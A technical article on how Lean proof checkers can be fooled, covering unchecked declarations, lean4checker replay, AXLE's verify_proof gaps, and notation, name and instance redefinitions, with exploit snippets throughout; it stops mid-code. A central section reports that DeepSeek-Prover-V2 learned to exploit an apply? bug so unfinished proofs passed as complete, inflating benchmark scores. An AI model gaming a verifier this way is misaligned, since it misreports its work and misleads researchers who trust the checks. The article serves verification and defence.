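The split removed the field that Limperg's code overwrote. In the elaborator environment, `env.constants` now fetches the table from the kernel environment, so changing the result only changes a copy. Metaprograms can still convert an elaborator environment to a kernel environment and back, but converting back discards the record of what Lean was elaborating. Lean may then fail to find definitions from earlier in the same file, although it still finds imported ones. Editing the table by hand has therefore become more awkward, as a side effect of making Lean faster.

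A metaprogram can also add an unchecked theorem by calling `addDeclCore` with its `doCheck` parameter set to false. The function returns a new environment that contains the unchecked declaration, and the metaprogram only has to make that environment the current one, as Limperg's command did. The effect is the same as with `debug.skipKernelTC`, but the option stays off.

`addDeclCore` is a public function, but Lean's documentation calls it "a plumbing function" and advises most users to call `Lean.addDecl` instead. Lean records whether each declaration was originally a theorem, a definition or something else. The documentation for the function that reads this record warns that the result may be wrong if someone circumvented `Lean.addDecl`.

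### What AXLE's verify_proof misses

The newer form of the exploit gets past at least one widely used verifier. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloud service for working with Lean proofs. The service, run by the company Axiom Math, had handled over 500 million requests by June 2026. One of its tools, `verify_proof`, takes a submitted file and a separate file of statements to prove. It rejects a submission that contains `sorry`, uses an axiom other than the standard three or proves a different statement. It also rejects declarations marked `unsafe`, a label for code that may use operations that bypass the kernel.

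These rules catch some exploits that a clean build misses. In one of the paper's examples, a submission defines a harmless-looking command that secretly declares an axiom of `False`. The file compiles, but `verify_proof` finds the axiom and rejects it. However, the tool does not recheck the environment. It relies on every declaration having entered through the normal route, where the kernel checks it. Xin and colleagues give an example from lean4checker's tests, in which a metaprogram calls `addDeclCore` with checking disabled to add a theorem of `False`. `verify_proof` accepts the theorem, while a checker that replays the environment rejects it.

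This was a deliberate choice, and Limperg is one of the paper's authors. Replaying an environment takes time, and `verify_proof` is far faster than the tools that do it. AXLE runs each request in its own sandbox, without network access or permission to write files. The sandbox keeps one submission from damaging the next, but it doesn't affect the verdict, because the exploit takes place entirely in Lean's memory while Lean processes the submission.

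Xin and colleagues justify the choice by saying that they expect the service's users to be "cooperating clients". They recommend a stricter checker for adversarial or external code. They haven't seen the exploit in production traffic, and in a random sample of 1,000 requests they found no proof that passed `verify_proof` but failed a stricter checker for a reason that affected soundness.

The sample is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because an exploit that gets past `verify_proof` can only be among the proofs it accepts, and most submissions failed. Comparator, one of the stricter tools, returned a result for 938 of the requests within the time limit. `verify_proof` had accepted 58 of these, and Comparator accepted the same 58. If 5% of all accepted proofs used the exploit, a random sample of 58 would contain none about one time in twenty. The result makes frequent cheating unlikely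 but provides little evidence about rare cases.

It is also unclear how far the idea of a cooperating client applies to prover models. The company or researcher who sends the request as the client may be honest, but a model wrote the proof. Xin and colleagues name reinforcement learning as one of the main uses of AXLE, and warn that a model would learn to game its reward if the verifier accepted `sorry`, unsound axioms or altered statements. The same reasoning applies to an unchecked theorem that `verify_proof` accepts.

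A training loop could keep most of the speed and still close this gap by replaying only the proofs that `verify_proof` accepts, which in the sample were about one submission in seventeen.

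## Replaying stored declarations through the kernel

Replay sends the declarations saved in Lean's compiled files through the kernel a second time, without running the code that produced them. Ullrich suggested this within two hours of Limperg's post and said a small Lean program to do it should be easy to write. Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, posted results from a working prototype about 17 hours after the original example and released it two days later as lean4checker. It was about 260 lines long, not counting the kernel. Its successor, leanchecker, comes with every current copy of Lean.

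### How replay works

Lean writes an .olean file after parsing and elaboration, so the file contains finished terms, which lean4checker loads as data. A command such as Limperg's `add_false` therefore doesn't run again, though the record it inserted is still in the file. Morrison wrote that the tool uses the kernel but "none of the elaborator or other frontend".

Loading compiled files can be unsafe because an ordinary import can run a module's initialization blocks. Carneiro checked lean4checker for this weakness and found no point at which custom code could change the relevant parts of its state. The only remaining attack he saw was corrupting the program's memory.

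In outline, the algorithm is:

```
replay(stored, table):
  for each name in stored, except unsafe and partial definitions:
    visit(name)
  compare the postponed constructors and recursors with table

visit(name):
  if name is not in stored, or was visited before: return
  mark name as visited
  visit every name that its type or value mentions
  if it is a constructor or recursor: postpone it
  otherwise: send it to the kernel, which checks it and adds it to table
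```

By default, `table` starts as the environment that the module's imports provide, and `stored` contains only the module's own declarations. With `--fresh`, `table` starts empty and `stored` also includes everything the module imports, down to the definition of the natural numbers.

The program visits the names a declaration mentions before sending that declaration to the kernel, which puts the declarations in dependency order. A lemma therefore reaches the kernel before any theorem that uses it. According to the documentation of Morrison's code, the program moves each name from a set called `remaining` to one called `pending` when it starts processing that name. This prevents an endless loop when a declaration refers to itself.

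Replay treats constructors and recursors separately because nobody submits them to the kernel on their own. An inductive type is a data type defined by listing its constructors, which are the ways to build its values. The natural numbers have two, zero and "the successor of n". From that list the kernel generates a recursor, the rule for induction and recursion over the type. The .olean file stores the type, each constructor and the recursor as separate records. Replay submits the type and its constructors as a single declaration and lets the kernel generate the rest. According to Lean's documentation, replay then checks that the stored constructors and recursors are identical to the generated ones. Replay stops with an error if they differ or if the kernel rejects a declaration.

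Replay skips definitions marked `unsafe` or `partial`. Unsafe definitions are for running programs, and the kernel does not let an ordinary theorem depend on one. A partial function is one that Lean has not shown to terminate. Lean's logic contains only an opaque constant for it, which has a name and a type but no definition that a proof can unfold. The code that runs is in a separate definition. Replay sends the opaque constant to the kernel and skips the code. A theorem that relied on a skipped definition from the same module would fail, because the kernel would not find the name.

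### Two false theorems under replay

Suppose a file called `Bogus.lean` inserts Limperg's theorem `falso` into the environment. With a current version of Lean, the user builds the project and then runs the checker on that module:

```
lake build
lake env leanchecker Bogus
```

Lake is Lean's build tool, and `lake env` gives the checker the location of the project's compiled files. The build succeeds, and the checker then loads the record for `falso`. The record refers only to `False`, which is already in the table from the imports, so the checker sends the record directly to the kernel.

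In Morrison's prototype, the kernel reported a "declaration type mismatch" for `falso` because the proof field has type `Prop` instead of `False`. Limperg's command would have triggered the same comparison originally if it had called `Lean.addDecl`.

Morrison also ran the prototype on a version of Miller's circular theorem, named `super_false`. During replay the name isn't in the table yet when the kernel checks the proof, and the prototype's output shows the result:

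```
(kernel) unknown constant 'super_false'
```

Rebuilding the table in order also catches the swapped definitions that Topaz described. For example, an .olean file can contain only one definition of "prime". If Lean originally checked two theorems against different definitions, and the theorems together imply `False`, at least one of them must fail when the kernel checks both against the same table.

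### The missing constructor check

The first release of lean4checker ignored constructors and recursors instead of comparing them. A few hours later, Henrik Böving asked in Limperg's thread whether someone could get a proof by inserting one by hand. Carneiro promptly wrote an example using `False`, an inductive type that has no proof because it has no constructors. The example added a record for a constructor of `False`, and the file passed lean4checker.

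Morrison explained that if a theorem in the same file used the fake constructor, replay would fail, because the tool had dropped the constructor and the kernel could not find it. But when the tool checked a second file that imported the first, it started from the imported environment, which contained the fake constructor, so the kernel accepted theorems that used it. Both files could therefore pass when checked separately, even though the second contained a false theorem.

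Within two hours of Böving's question, Morrison added the `--fresh` option and the comparison with the kernel's own constructors and recursors. The tool now rejects a fake constructor in the file that creates it.

Carneiro thought the underlying problem was that Lean's environment was not designed for replay. It stores the results of past declarations, so the checker has to reconstruct the original declarations from them, a process he called "very lossy". The record for an inductive type has several fields, and the rest of Lean relies on them being consistent. Any field that a checker fails to compare could allow an exploit. Carneiro pointed to a similar problem with quotients, the built-in construction for grouping elements of a type, whose records could misstate the type of a basic operation. Morrison's fix still did not cover those records. Carneiro would have preferred Lean to store the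 original list of declarations, much as Lean 3's export format did.

A `--fresh` run is less exposed to such omissions. If the checker ignores a bad record, that record never enters the table, and any later theorem that needs it fails. Module-by-module checking accepts imported records without rechecking them, so it relies on the comparison made when each imported module was checked.

### Checking one module or everything

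Without `--fresh`, lean4checker checks each module independently, so a computer can check many at once. According to the tool's original instructions, leanprover's *Recheck a compiled Lean olean file using the Lean kernel* (2023), running it without naming a module checked every compiled file on the search path in parallel, including Lean itself and all dependencies. In September 2023, Morrison measured about six minutes per run for Mathlib.

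With `--fresh`, the tool sends everything through one kernel in a single thread. Morrison advised users to "brew coffee" before trying it on Mathlib and did not intend it for regular use. Carneiro replied that a full check could also run in parallel, much as Lake builds independent modules, but that a parallel version would be more complicated to program.

The Lean Language Reference recommends `--fresh` on the module that contains the theorem of interest. Leaving the option out saves time when the user already trusts some modules, such as an established library. Using it gives more protection against bugs in Lean itself, because a module-by-module check starts from the result of an import, and the manual lists import handling among the places where Lean could mismanage the kernel's state.

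The faster mode is attractive for a training loop because the operator can check Mathlib once with `--fresh` and then replay only each submission's own declarations. This works only if submissions cannot change Mathlib's compiled files. Building a submission runs its code, and if that code alters an imported file, replay will start from the altered version.

Morrison proposed running lean4checker regularly in Mathlib's continuous integration, the automatic builds and tests that a project runs on proposed changes. If six minutes was too long, Mathlib could run it on a schedule or only on changed files and the files that depend on them. The Lean manual now recommends the check in continuous integration for any project, both to catch bugs in Lean's handling of declarations and as "a deterrent against simple attacks". GitHub projects that use the ready-made `lean-action` can turn it on by setting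 `lean4checker: true`.

Regular checks also help locate faults. Srinivas worried about a malicious file deep in a chain of hundreds of dependencies, too many for any reviewer to read. Carneiro answered that the search would be short, because a rejected proof belongs to a specific module and package. He added that the fault might actually be in the tactic that generated the proof, which could be elsewhere.

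### What a pass leaves open

A pass with `--fresh` means that the kernel accepted every declaration it received, starting from an empty table. This rules out the unchecked theorems that the build and the axiom report miss, including those made with `debug.skipKernelTC`. A pass does not mean that the theorems are true. These two lines get through replay without an error:

```lean
axiom cheat : False
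theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 5 := cheat.elim
```

The kernel accepts any axiom whose statement is a proper type, and the theorem does follow from `cheat`. A proof that contains `sorry` passes for the same reason. Carneiro (2023), in *soundness bug*, warned that lean4checker does not list the axioms a proof uses, so a script that checks only for errors can accept a proof from a bad axiom. Wieser (2025), in *Checking axioms with leanchecker*, asked for an option to forbid all but the standard axioms. SafeVerify's developer replied that SafeVerify, which is based on lean4checker, already adds this test. The Lean manual still treats the axiom report as a separate step. The report reads proof terms without checking them, so it complements replay, which checks them but does not list their axioms.

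Proofs that run compiled code were a special case for several years. In October 2023 Carneiro posted a proof of `False` built on a function that reads a random byte and returns true or false. At the time, the kernel could call compiled code through `Lean.reduceBool`. One theorem stated that the function returned false, and another that it returned true. The kernel accepted both when the function happened to return the stated value each time, which occurred about one time in four. The axiom report for the contradiction was empty.

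lean4checker rejected the example, but for an unrelated reason. It restores declarations without their compiled code, so the kernel had nothing to run and reported an unknown declaration. Timo Carlin-Burns found that it gave the same error for a harmless proof about a function that always returns true. Morrison considered the rejection the desired result. Carneiro thought the tool should accept such proofs and leave it to the axiom report to show that they depended on trusting the compiler.

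Lean has since moved toward Carneiro's position. Since version 4.29.0, according to the Lean Language Reference, tactics that use native evaluation have introduced a separate axiom for each computation, and version 4.35.0 removed the older mechanism for trusting the compiler. Replay would not reject such an axiom, so anyone who wants to exclude these proofs now has to check the axiom report.

Replay also does not check that the file contains the intended theorem. A file with no theorems passes, as does one that states its main result with the keyword `example`, which Lean uses for unnamed demonstrations and does not save. Morrison noted that lean4checker misses the use of a fake constructor in an `example` but catches it in a named theorem.

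This can be hard to check by eye in a large project. The Equational Theories project, for example, uses Lean to settle which algebraic laws imply which others, and it had explicitly proved 10,657 implications true and 586,925 false. In *Checks for correctness*, Rute (2025) asked the project whether anyone had confirmed that all of these proofs reached lean4checker and that none used `sorryAx`. Rute had no particular reason to suspect a problem, but a clean result from the checker would not have confirmed either point.

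Even if a theorem with the right name is present, its statement may not mean what the reader thinks. If a file redefines `+` before stating a theorem, replay confirms the theorem about the redefined `+`.

### Damaged files and compromised machines

lean4checker trusts the structure of the .olean files it reads. Lean maps these files directly into memory to load them quickly, without first checking that they are well formed. Breitner pointed out in Limperg's thread that a "poisonous" file could contain invalid data structures or overwrite parts of the checker's memory. The manual gives invalid pointers and invalid text data as examples. Someone later used a malformed number to get a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem past lean4checker. Protection against this requires exporting the proof to a simpler format that a separate program can validate.

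Files can also be damaged by accident. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) explains that, until that version, Lean could leave a truncated .olean file without reporting an error when the disk was full. According to leanprover's instructions, lean4checker rejects files from a computer that uses a different software library for very large integers, because the stored data depends on that library. leanprover therefore advises against relying on compiled files downloaded from a cache.

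Rebuilding the files locally is also risky, because it runs the author's code. Anne Baanen said that a Lean file could replace lean4checker with a program that prints "Looks good to me". Morrison thought this was getting silly, since a C program could replace the C compiler in the same sense. Wieser suggested keeping the checker on a read-only file system, and Böving suggested copying the compiled files into a virtual machine and running the checker there. Both precautions would stop Baanen's trick but wouldn't help against a malformed .olean file, which does its damage when the checker loads it.

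lean4checker uses Lean's official kernel, so it is "not an external verifier", according to its instructions. Starting a new process helps against some kernel bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one that needed a malicious metaprogram in the same process as the kernel, and replay runs no metaprograms. But an error in the kernel's rules that produces a wrong result for a term will normally produce it again during replay. A separately written kernel is more likely to catch the error.

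### From lean4checker to leanchecker

The replay code and the command-line tool have long been separate. The code is a library inside Lean called `Lean.Replay`, and lean4checker was a small program in its own repository that used it. In November 2024 Carneiro asked Morrison why the library wasn't in lean4checker, where it would be easier to fix. Morrison was open to moving it but then remembered that Lean's REPL, which lets other software send commands to Lean, also used it. Several tools therefore share the replay code, and any fix or bug in it affects all of them.

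Keeping the tool separate inconvenienced users, who needed a version of lean4checker that matched their version of Lean. Arthur Paulino raised this in 2023 and proposed a Lake setting that would turn the check on, but Morrison preferred a separate repository at the time. Lean's developers eventually brought the tool into Lean. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.28.0* (2026), dated 17 February, announced that lean4checker was available as `leanchecker`. The notice on the old repository, Lean's *Deprecated*, directs users to the built-in version and states that the repository will be archived, which had happened by the end of March.

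The original replay function took an elaborator environment and returned one, although the kernel needs only the kernel environment. After Lean split the two, replay had to convert between them, using a function that Lean's developers considered unstable. In July 2026 they deprecated the old replay function in favour of `Lean.Kernel.Environment.replay`, which works on the kernel environment throughout. The change reached users in version 4.34.0 in September. Developers of other checkers have to switch to the new name, though the old one still works with a warning.

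The Lean Language Reference still gives instructions for the tool under its old name, `lean4checker`. It presents replay as a check for projects whose authors are not "very cunningly malicious". For unreviewed AI-generated proofs, it recommends comparator, which builds the proof in a sandbox and exports it before checking.

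## DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the tactic that hid an unfinished proof

Replay can only check declarations that Lean has stored. In May 2025, Lean users discovered that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had written proofs that Lean 4.9.0 appeared to accept without storing any theorem, so lean4checker had nothing to reject. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released the model a few days earlier in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. Most of the known cases come from the smaller model.

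### A surprising result on PutnamBench

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested both models on PutnamBench, a collection of problems from a North American undergraduate mathematics competition, written as Lean theorems. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the larger model solved 49 of 658 problems, far more than earlier provers. The smaller model solved 23 when it wrote Lean code directly, without reasoning in words first, including 13 that the larger model had missed. Together, the two models solved 62.

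Ren and colleagues presented this as an "unexpected finding" under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning". They noticed that the small model often used `Cardinal.toNat` and `Cardinal.natCast_inj` from Mathlib, while the large model did not. A cardinal is the size of a set, which may be infinite. `Cardinal.toNat` turns a finite cardinal into a natural number, and `Cardinal.natCast_inj` states that two natural numbers are equal exactly when they are equal as cardinals. Ren and colleagues concluded that the small model had learned to handle problems that need careful work with cardinals.

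In hindsight, the PutnamBench scores looked odd. The small model solved 23 problems without reasoning but only 11 when it reasoned before writing its proof. The large model solved only 16 without reasoning, fewer than the small one. The results on ProofNet, a benchmark of textbook problems, followed the usual pattern. Reasoning raised the small model's score from 24.7% to 29.6%, and the large model did better than the small one both with and without reasoning.

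The day after the release, Wang Jingting questioned the two small-model proofs printed in the paper's appendix, posting in the discussion that Jiang (2025) had started with *DeepSeek-Prover V2*. Both proofs used a tactic called `apply?`, and apart from that step they seemed to prove nothing of substance. Rute agreed that the proof looked wrong, since it ignored most of the problem's assumptions. InfoQ (2025) quoted similar concerns from Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI. Users then found `apply?` in one of the 439 proofs DeepSeek had published for miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly school-level competition problems.

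### How the error and the warning disappeared

`apply?` searches the library for lemmas that might fit the current goal and prints them as suggestions for people who are partway through a proof. If none of the lemmas finishes the goal, the tactic closes it with `sorry`. Wieser explained that this spares users an "unsolved goals" error about a goal they are still working on.

Normally, Lean then warns that the declaration uses `sorry`. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous DeepSeek prover, said that that prover's checking program relied on such warnings and that the new version probably did the same. Rute had wondered why the model didn't use `apply?` everywhere, given that it can close any goal. Using `apply?` alone would not have earned a reward, because the warning disappeared only when the proof also contained a particular error, which the cardinals caused.

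The following false theorem has the same structure as the model's proofs, but with an open `sorry` where the model would write `apply?`:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem all_equal (n k : Nat) : n = k := by
  calc
    n = Cardinal.toNat n := by simp
    _ = Cardinal.toNat k := by sorry
    _ = k := by simp
```

The first and last steps convert a number to a cardinal and back, which changes nothing. The middle step is the whole theorem, and it has no proof. The conversion matters because Lean sorts types into levels, called universes, to avoid paradoxes such as those that arise from a set of all sets. Every cardinal belongs to some level, but this proof doesn't determine which one. Lean 4.9.0 makes the undetermined level a parameter of the proof, then reports an error because the theorem's statement has no such parameter.

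With `apply?` in the middle step, Lean 4.9.0 reported nothing. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced this to three events:

1. `apply?` found no proof and filled the gap with `sorryAx`, marked as "synthetic". The mark is meant for gaps that Lean has already reported as errors, but `apply?` had not reported one.
2. Lean detected the undetermined universe level and raised an error. Its message contained the synthetic placeholder. Lean hides such messages because they usually just repeat the consequences of an earlier error, so it hid this one too.
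3. The hidden error still stopped the elaborator. Lean never reached `addDecl`, which would have sent the theorem to the kernel and printed the warning about `sorry`.

Zhu reduced the fault to a three-line "proof" of `False`. The editor showed no errors or warnings, and the project built successfully even with an option that treats warnings as failures. lean4checker also returned success.

Users took most of a day to get this far. They first suspected Lean's REPL and then a limit on how many messages the editor underlines. One of the faulty proofs produced about 800 lines of suggestions, so it seemed plausible that the suggestions had crowded out the warning. Zhu initially thought the cardinals were irrelevant, but then found that they triggered the fault.

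Morrison classified the fault as a user interface bug, because nobody could use the apparent proof of `False` to prove anything else. Rute had first called it a soundness bug, and Patrick Massot objected that this term refers to the kernel. Massot mainly blamed an AI pipeline that didn't check whether the kernel had accepted the proof. Rute replied that almost no Lean users check their proofs outside Lean. Massot was right about the kernel, which never received these theorems. But DeepSeek would have missed the problem even if it had added lean4checker, the stronger check that experts usually recommended.

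### What happened to the theorem

On Lean 4.9.0, Zhu's theorem never entered the environment. Morrison showed this by trying to use it on the next line of the file, where Lean reported an unknown identifier.

Later versions treat the same proof differently. Version 4.13.0 moved the check for undetermined universe levels to a later stage and let Lean recover from more errors. According to Zhu, this allows Lean to finish elaborating the theorem, store it with `sorryAx` in its proof, and print the usual warning. Morrison confirmed the difference with an autograder that Rob Lewis had written for students' Lean homework. The results differ between the two versions as follows:

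| Check | Lean 4.9.0 (theorem missing) | Lean 4.15.0 (theorem stored with `sorryAx`) |
|---|---|---|
| Build messages | No error, no `sorry` warning | `sorry` warning |
| Search for "sorry" in the source | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |
| lean4checker | Passes | Passes |
| Axiom report | "Unknown constant" | Lists `sorryAx` |
| Lewis's autograder | "Declaration not found in submission" | "Proof contains sorry" |

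lean4checker passes both versions for different reasons. On 4.9.0 the theorem isn't in the compiled file. On 4.15.0 it is, but the kernel accepts `sorryAx` like any other axiom.

The axiom report catches both, but a script that only searches the output for `sorryAx` would miss the older version, which produces a message about an unknown constant instead. Rute therefore proposed that a theorem should pass only if Lean prints its axioms and the list contains nothing beyond the standard three.

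Zhu also found a case where the axiom report was wrong. On Lean 4.19.0, a theorem with an undetermined universe level and an ordinary `sorry` produced an error message, but the axiom report listed no axioms for it. Lean had recorded the theorem in the elaborator's environment but not in the kernel's, and the command that prints the report skipped names missing from the kernel's environment. Zhu came across the bug while testing the miniF2F proof by DeepSeek's model on a newer version of Lean. The model did not exploit the bug, which first appeared long after version 4.9.0. Since Lean still reported an error, Zhu recommended checking both the build messages and the axiom report.

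The change in 4.13.0 did not fix the underlying defect, because `apply?` still inserted a synthetic placeholder without reporting an error. On 3 May 2025, Zhu showed that this could still hide messages in the newest version of Lean, using a definition marked `partial` with `apply?` inside its type. Two days later, Morrison announced a fix for version 4.20.0. Zhu had also suggested that `apply?` should stop closing goals it cannot prove, but Massot didn't want to make Lean less pleasant for people just to accommodate AI agents.

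### Checking that the theorem exists

Morrison argued that any AI pipeline or autograder should confirm that the theorem it asked for is in the environment, because a file can redefine the word `theorem` to do nothing. Every theorem in that file would then appear to succeed, but Lean would store none of them.

The simplest test is to ask for the theorem by name after the submission has run:

```lean
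#print axioms putnam_2005_a4
-- Lean 4.9.0: unknown constant 'putnam_2005_a4'
```

A checker should look up each theorem by its name in the benchmark, because a program that checks only the theorems in the compiled file won't detect that a required one is missing. Matching the name isn't enough, because a submission could store an easier theorem under it. Lewis's autograder and SafeVerify therefore compare the submission with a reference file. When SafeVerify's developer adapted the tool to Lean 4.9.0 and ran it on the miniF2F proofs, it reported that the theorem with the `apply?` proof was "not found in submission".

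In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, Rute (2025) recommended that DeepSeek combine a full build, the axiom report, lean4checker and the autograder. SafeVerify's developer replied that labs should use the safest available checks during training too, even though they are slower. A lab that discovers an exploit afterwards may already have used much of its computing budget rewarding it.

DeepSeek's training method shows how this could happen. Ren and colleagues used the same kind of pass-or-fail reward as Kim and Yun, with 32 attempts per theorem. Under Kim and Yun's formula, one false success among 31 failures would score about 5.6. In an earlier stage, DeepSeek also added accepted proofs to its training data, so a later model could learn the trick by imitating them. The small model was trained both with reinforcement learning and on proofs from other stages, and any of these stages could have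 introduced the trick. The previous model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, used the same version of Lean, but Xin had not seen `apply?` in any of its proofs.

### What DeepSeek corrected

Ren and colleagues revised their paper in the summer of 2025 and, according to Rute and SafeVerify's developer, acknowledged in the new version that the small model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. The cardinal lemmas, which the original version presented as evidence of mathematical skill, were part of a method for getting unfinished proofs past the checker. Zhu remarked that learning to exploit a bug in the testing environment could still count as skill discovery.

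The large model's main result held up much better. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, checked all 49 of the model's proofs with SafeVerify, and every one passed. He then compared the proofs with the original problems and found that two of the Lean statements had mistakes that made them much too easy. After the statements were corrected, the model's score was 47 out of 657.

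DeepSeek also removed the `apply?` proof from its published miniF2F solutions and lowered the count in one category of the validation set from 18 to 17. The main miniF2F result did not change, because it came from the separate test set. *ProofGate*, an audit of published proofs, later examined the axioms behind 438 DeepSeek proofs for miniF2F, one fewer than in the original release, and found no `sorry` in any of them.

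It is unclear which model wrote the removed proof. The revised paper attributes the exploit to the 7B model and describes it as absent from the 671B model's output. SafeVerify's developer suspected that the 671B model had used it too, because the corrected count was in a table of that model's results. However, the original paper explains that the validation results also include proofs collected during training, in a process where a general-purpose model split problems into steps for a 7B prover to attempt. That prover could therefore have written the faulty step.

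### The 2026 audit

More than a year later, in August 2026, Vamshi and Yang found that the small model still produced unfinished proofs that passed as complete, this time on Lean 4.15.0. They were testing whether provers find more proofs with tree search than with whole-proof sampling, in which a model writes many complete attempts. In their tree search, one copy of a model proposes intermediate steps, another rates them, and a third uses them to write full proofs. The search then focuses on branches with good ratings and a high share of attempts that compile.

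They ran three models, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, on miniF2F, PutnamBench and two sets of physics problems. For every proof that compiled, they added `#print axioms` with the theorem's name and compiled the file again. If the output listed `sorryAx`, they removed the proof from the score. Because the audit covered every proof that compiled, not just those with `apply?` or cardinals, it could also catch unfinished proofs that looked nothing like the earlier ones.

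Only DeepSeek's model lost any proofs, and only on PutnamBench. The table shows how many of the 659 problems it solved before and after the audit, alongside the results for Goedel-Prover, which did not change:

| Method | Attempts per problem | DeepSeek before | DeepSeek after | Goedel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-proof sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 18 |
| Whole-proof sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 22 |
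| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 26 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 36 |

The audit reversed the ranking of the two models under tree search. With 128 attempts, DeepSeek's model had appeared to beat Goedel-Prover 44 to 36, but after the audit it trailed 25 to 36. The false proofs also exaggerated the benefit of extra attempts. With whole-proof sampling, going from 32 to 128 attempts seemed to add five solved problems, but the audited score rose by only one.

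Tree search produced more false proofs than whole-proof sampling, but Vamshi and Yang decline to attribute the difference to the search method. They ran PutnamBench only once per setting, and tree search also found more valid proofs. With 128 attempts, false proofs made up 44% of the apparent successes under whole-proof sampling and 43% under tree search. With 32 attempts, the shares were 31% and 41%, but that difference rests on only a few proofs. Tree search could in principle amplify an exploit, because a false success raises the value of its branch and the search then makes more attempts there. Vamshi and Yang say the search might increase the number of false proofs from a model that already produces them, but they found no sign that it creates a new exploit.

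Their explanation of how the proofs were accepted is less convincing. They attribute the false acceptances to the bug in Lean 4.9.0 and state that it persists in 4.15.0. But that bug prevents Lean from storing the theorem, so the axiom report would have failed with an unknown constant error. Their example, a proof about towers of powers of 2, does not use cardinals. It tries several tactics on the hardest step and falls back on `apply?` when they fail. Lean stored this theorem, and the axiom report listed `sorryAx`.

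According to Zhu, Lean 4.15.0 should also have printed a warning for such a proof. Vamshi and Yang describe their original test as a scan of the source for the word "sorry", which would miss a placeholder inserted by `apply?` on any version of Lean. That scan is the most likely reason the proofs passed. Kimina Lean Server, the checking server they used, can detect such placeholders. In May 2025, Marco Dos Santos had run it on the first proof in DeepSeek's appendix, and it reported that the proof was valid only if `sorry` was allowed.

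The suspicious pattern did not carry over to the other benchmarks. On one of the physics sets, DeepSeek's model wrote proofs with it for one of 200 problems, and none of those proofs compiled. Vamshi and Yang suggest that the model lacked the knowledge of formal physics to write the code around `apply?` correctly. The trick only fills a gap in a proof, so the rest of the file still has to compile.

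## Redefined symbols, names and instances

Even when a theorem is in the environment and its proof is complete, it may not be the theorem that the source file appears to state. The elaborator builds the statement that the kernel checks, using the notation, names and type class instances in force at that point in the file. A submission can change any of these without changing the benchmark's text of the theorem, so that the kernel correctly accepts a proof of an easier statement.

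According to the Lean Language Reference, the editor's blue check marks show that the kernel accepted the statement as Lean elaborated it with the syntax and instances of the current file and its imports, and this syntax and these instances may differ from the usual ones.

### Notation and macros

Lean expands macros before it elaborates a statement. The symbol `+` is itself a macro, which turns `x + y` into an application of the general addition function `HAdd.hAdd`. Anyone can add another macro for the same symbol, and Lean tries the newest one first:

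```lean
macro_rules
  | `($x + $y) => `($x * $y)

theorem odd_sum : 3 + 3 = 9 := rfl
```

The new macro replaces the sum with a product, so the elaborator works on `3 * 3 = 9`, which is true, and the kernel accepts it. The stored term contains the multiplication function and no record of the plus sign. Unless the author marks such a macro `local`, it normally also applies in every file that imports this one.

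Running `#check odd_sum` would show the stored statement as `3 * 3 = 9`, unless the file also changed how Lean prints products. The frontend produces this output, and users can customize it. Lean's `notation` command, for example, usually creates a printing rule along with the parsing rule. A rule that printed products with a plus sign would make `#check` show `3 + 3 = 9` again.

### Names that shadow the library

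Every definition in Lean has a full name, such as `Real.sqrt` for Mathlib's square root on the real numbers. After `open Real`, an author can shorten this to `sqrt`. To resolve a short name, the elaborator first searches the namespace the code is in. If it finds nothing there, it searches top-level definitions and the opened namespaces together, and reports an ambiguity if more than one candidate fits.

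Xin and colleagues use a false theorem about square roots to show what AXLE's `verify_proof` rejects. Slightly tidied, the file reads:

```lean
import Mathlib

namespace hack
def sqrt (r : ℝ) := r
end hack

open hack
theorem impossible : sqrt 4 = 4 := by rfl
```

This `sqrt` returns its input unchanged. The file opens `hack` but not `Real`, so `hack.sqrt` is the only candidate and Lean has no ambiguity to report. The visible text and the two possible statements behind it are:

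```
text in the file:           sqrt 4 = 4
statement a reader expects: Real.sqrt 4 = 4
statement Lean stores:      hack.sqrt 4 = 4
```

The expected statement is false, since the square root of 4 is 2. The stored one unfolds to 4 = 4, which `rfl` proves.

Baliuka (2023), in *Cheating detection in Lean?*, asked how a reader could detect a larger version of this trick, in which someone submits millions of lines of Lean in a file called `EvilStuff`, together with a short file that uses them to prove Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis`, and may have redefined that name. Johan Commelin, a mathematician who works on Mathlib, answered that Lean complains if a file tries to shadow a Mathlib definition. This is true of full names, because Lean refuses two definitions with the same full name, but `hack.sqrt` and `Real.sqrt` can coexist.

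Commelin also suggested a test that does catch shadowing. The reader writes a new file that imports both Mathlib and the submission, then uses the submitted theorem to prove Mathlib's version. If the submitted theorem is about the submission's own `RiemannHypothesis`, this step fails. Baliuka objected that macros from the submission would still apply in the new file. Wieser's solution was to load the submission from a separate Lean program and extract the stored proof directly, without relying on the submission's syntax.

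In the same discussion, Jason Yuen declared an axiom asserting `False`, named it `prοpext` with the Greek letter omicron in place of the "o", and used it to prove 2 + 2 = 5. The axiom report lists it, but on screen the name looks like the standard `propext`. Yuen pointed out that a program comparing the names would detect the difference.

### How Lean chooses an instance

Symbols such as `+` and `∣` (divides) get their meaning on each type from a type class instance. A file can change that meaning by supplying a new instance, without a macro or a duplicate name such as a second `sqrt`.

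According to the Lean Language Reference's *Instance Synthesis*, Lean tries candidate instances in order of declared priority, and among those with equal priority it prefers the most recent. Once it finds an instance for a fully specified problem, it does not look for others. This saves time but relies on instances being "morally canonical", meaning that any instance Lean finds is as good as any other. Library authors try to make this true, but Lean does not check it.

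The manual shows how easily a new instance can override an existing one. It defines addition on pairs of natural numbers in the obvious way, then defines a function that introduces its own addition, which always returns (0, 0). Inside that function, (1, 2) + (5, 2) evaluates to (0, 0).

Wieser gave a similar example in Limperg's 2023 thread. With a name added to the instance and a theorem that uses it, the example is:

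```lean
-- in a file somewhere among the imports
instance alwaysFive : Add Nat where
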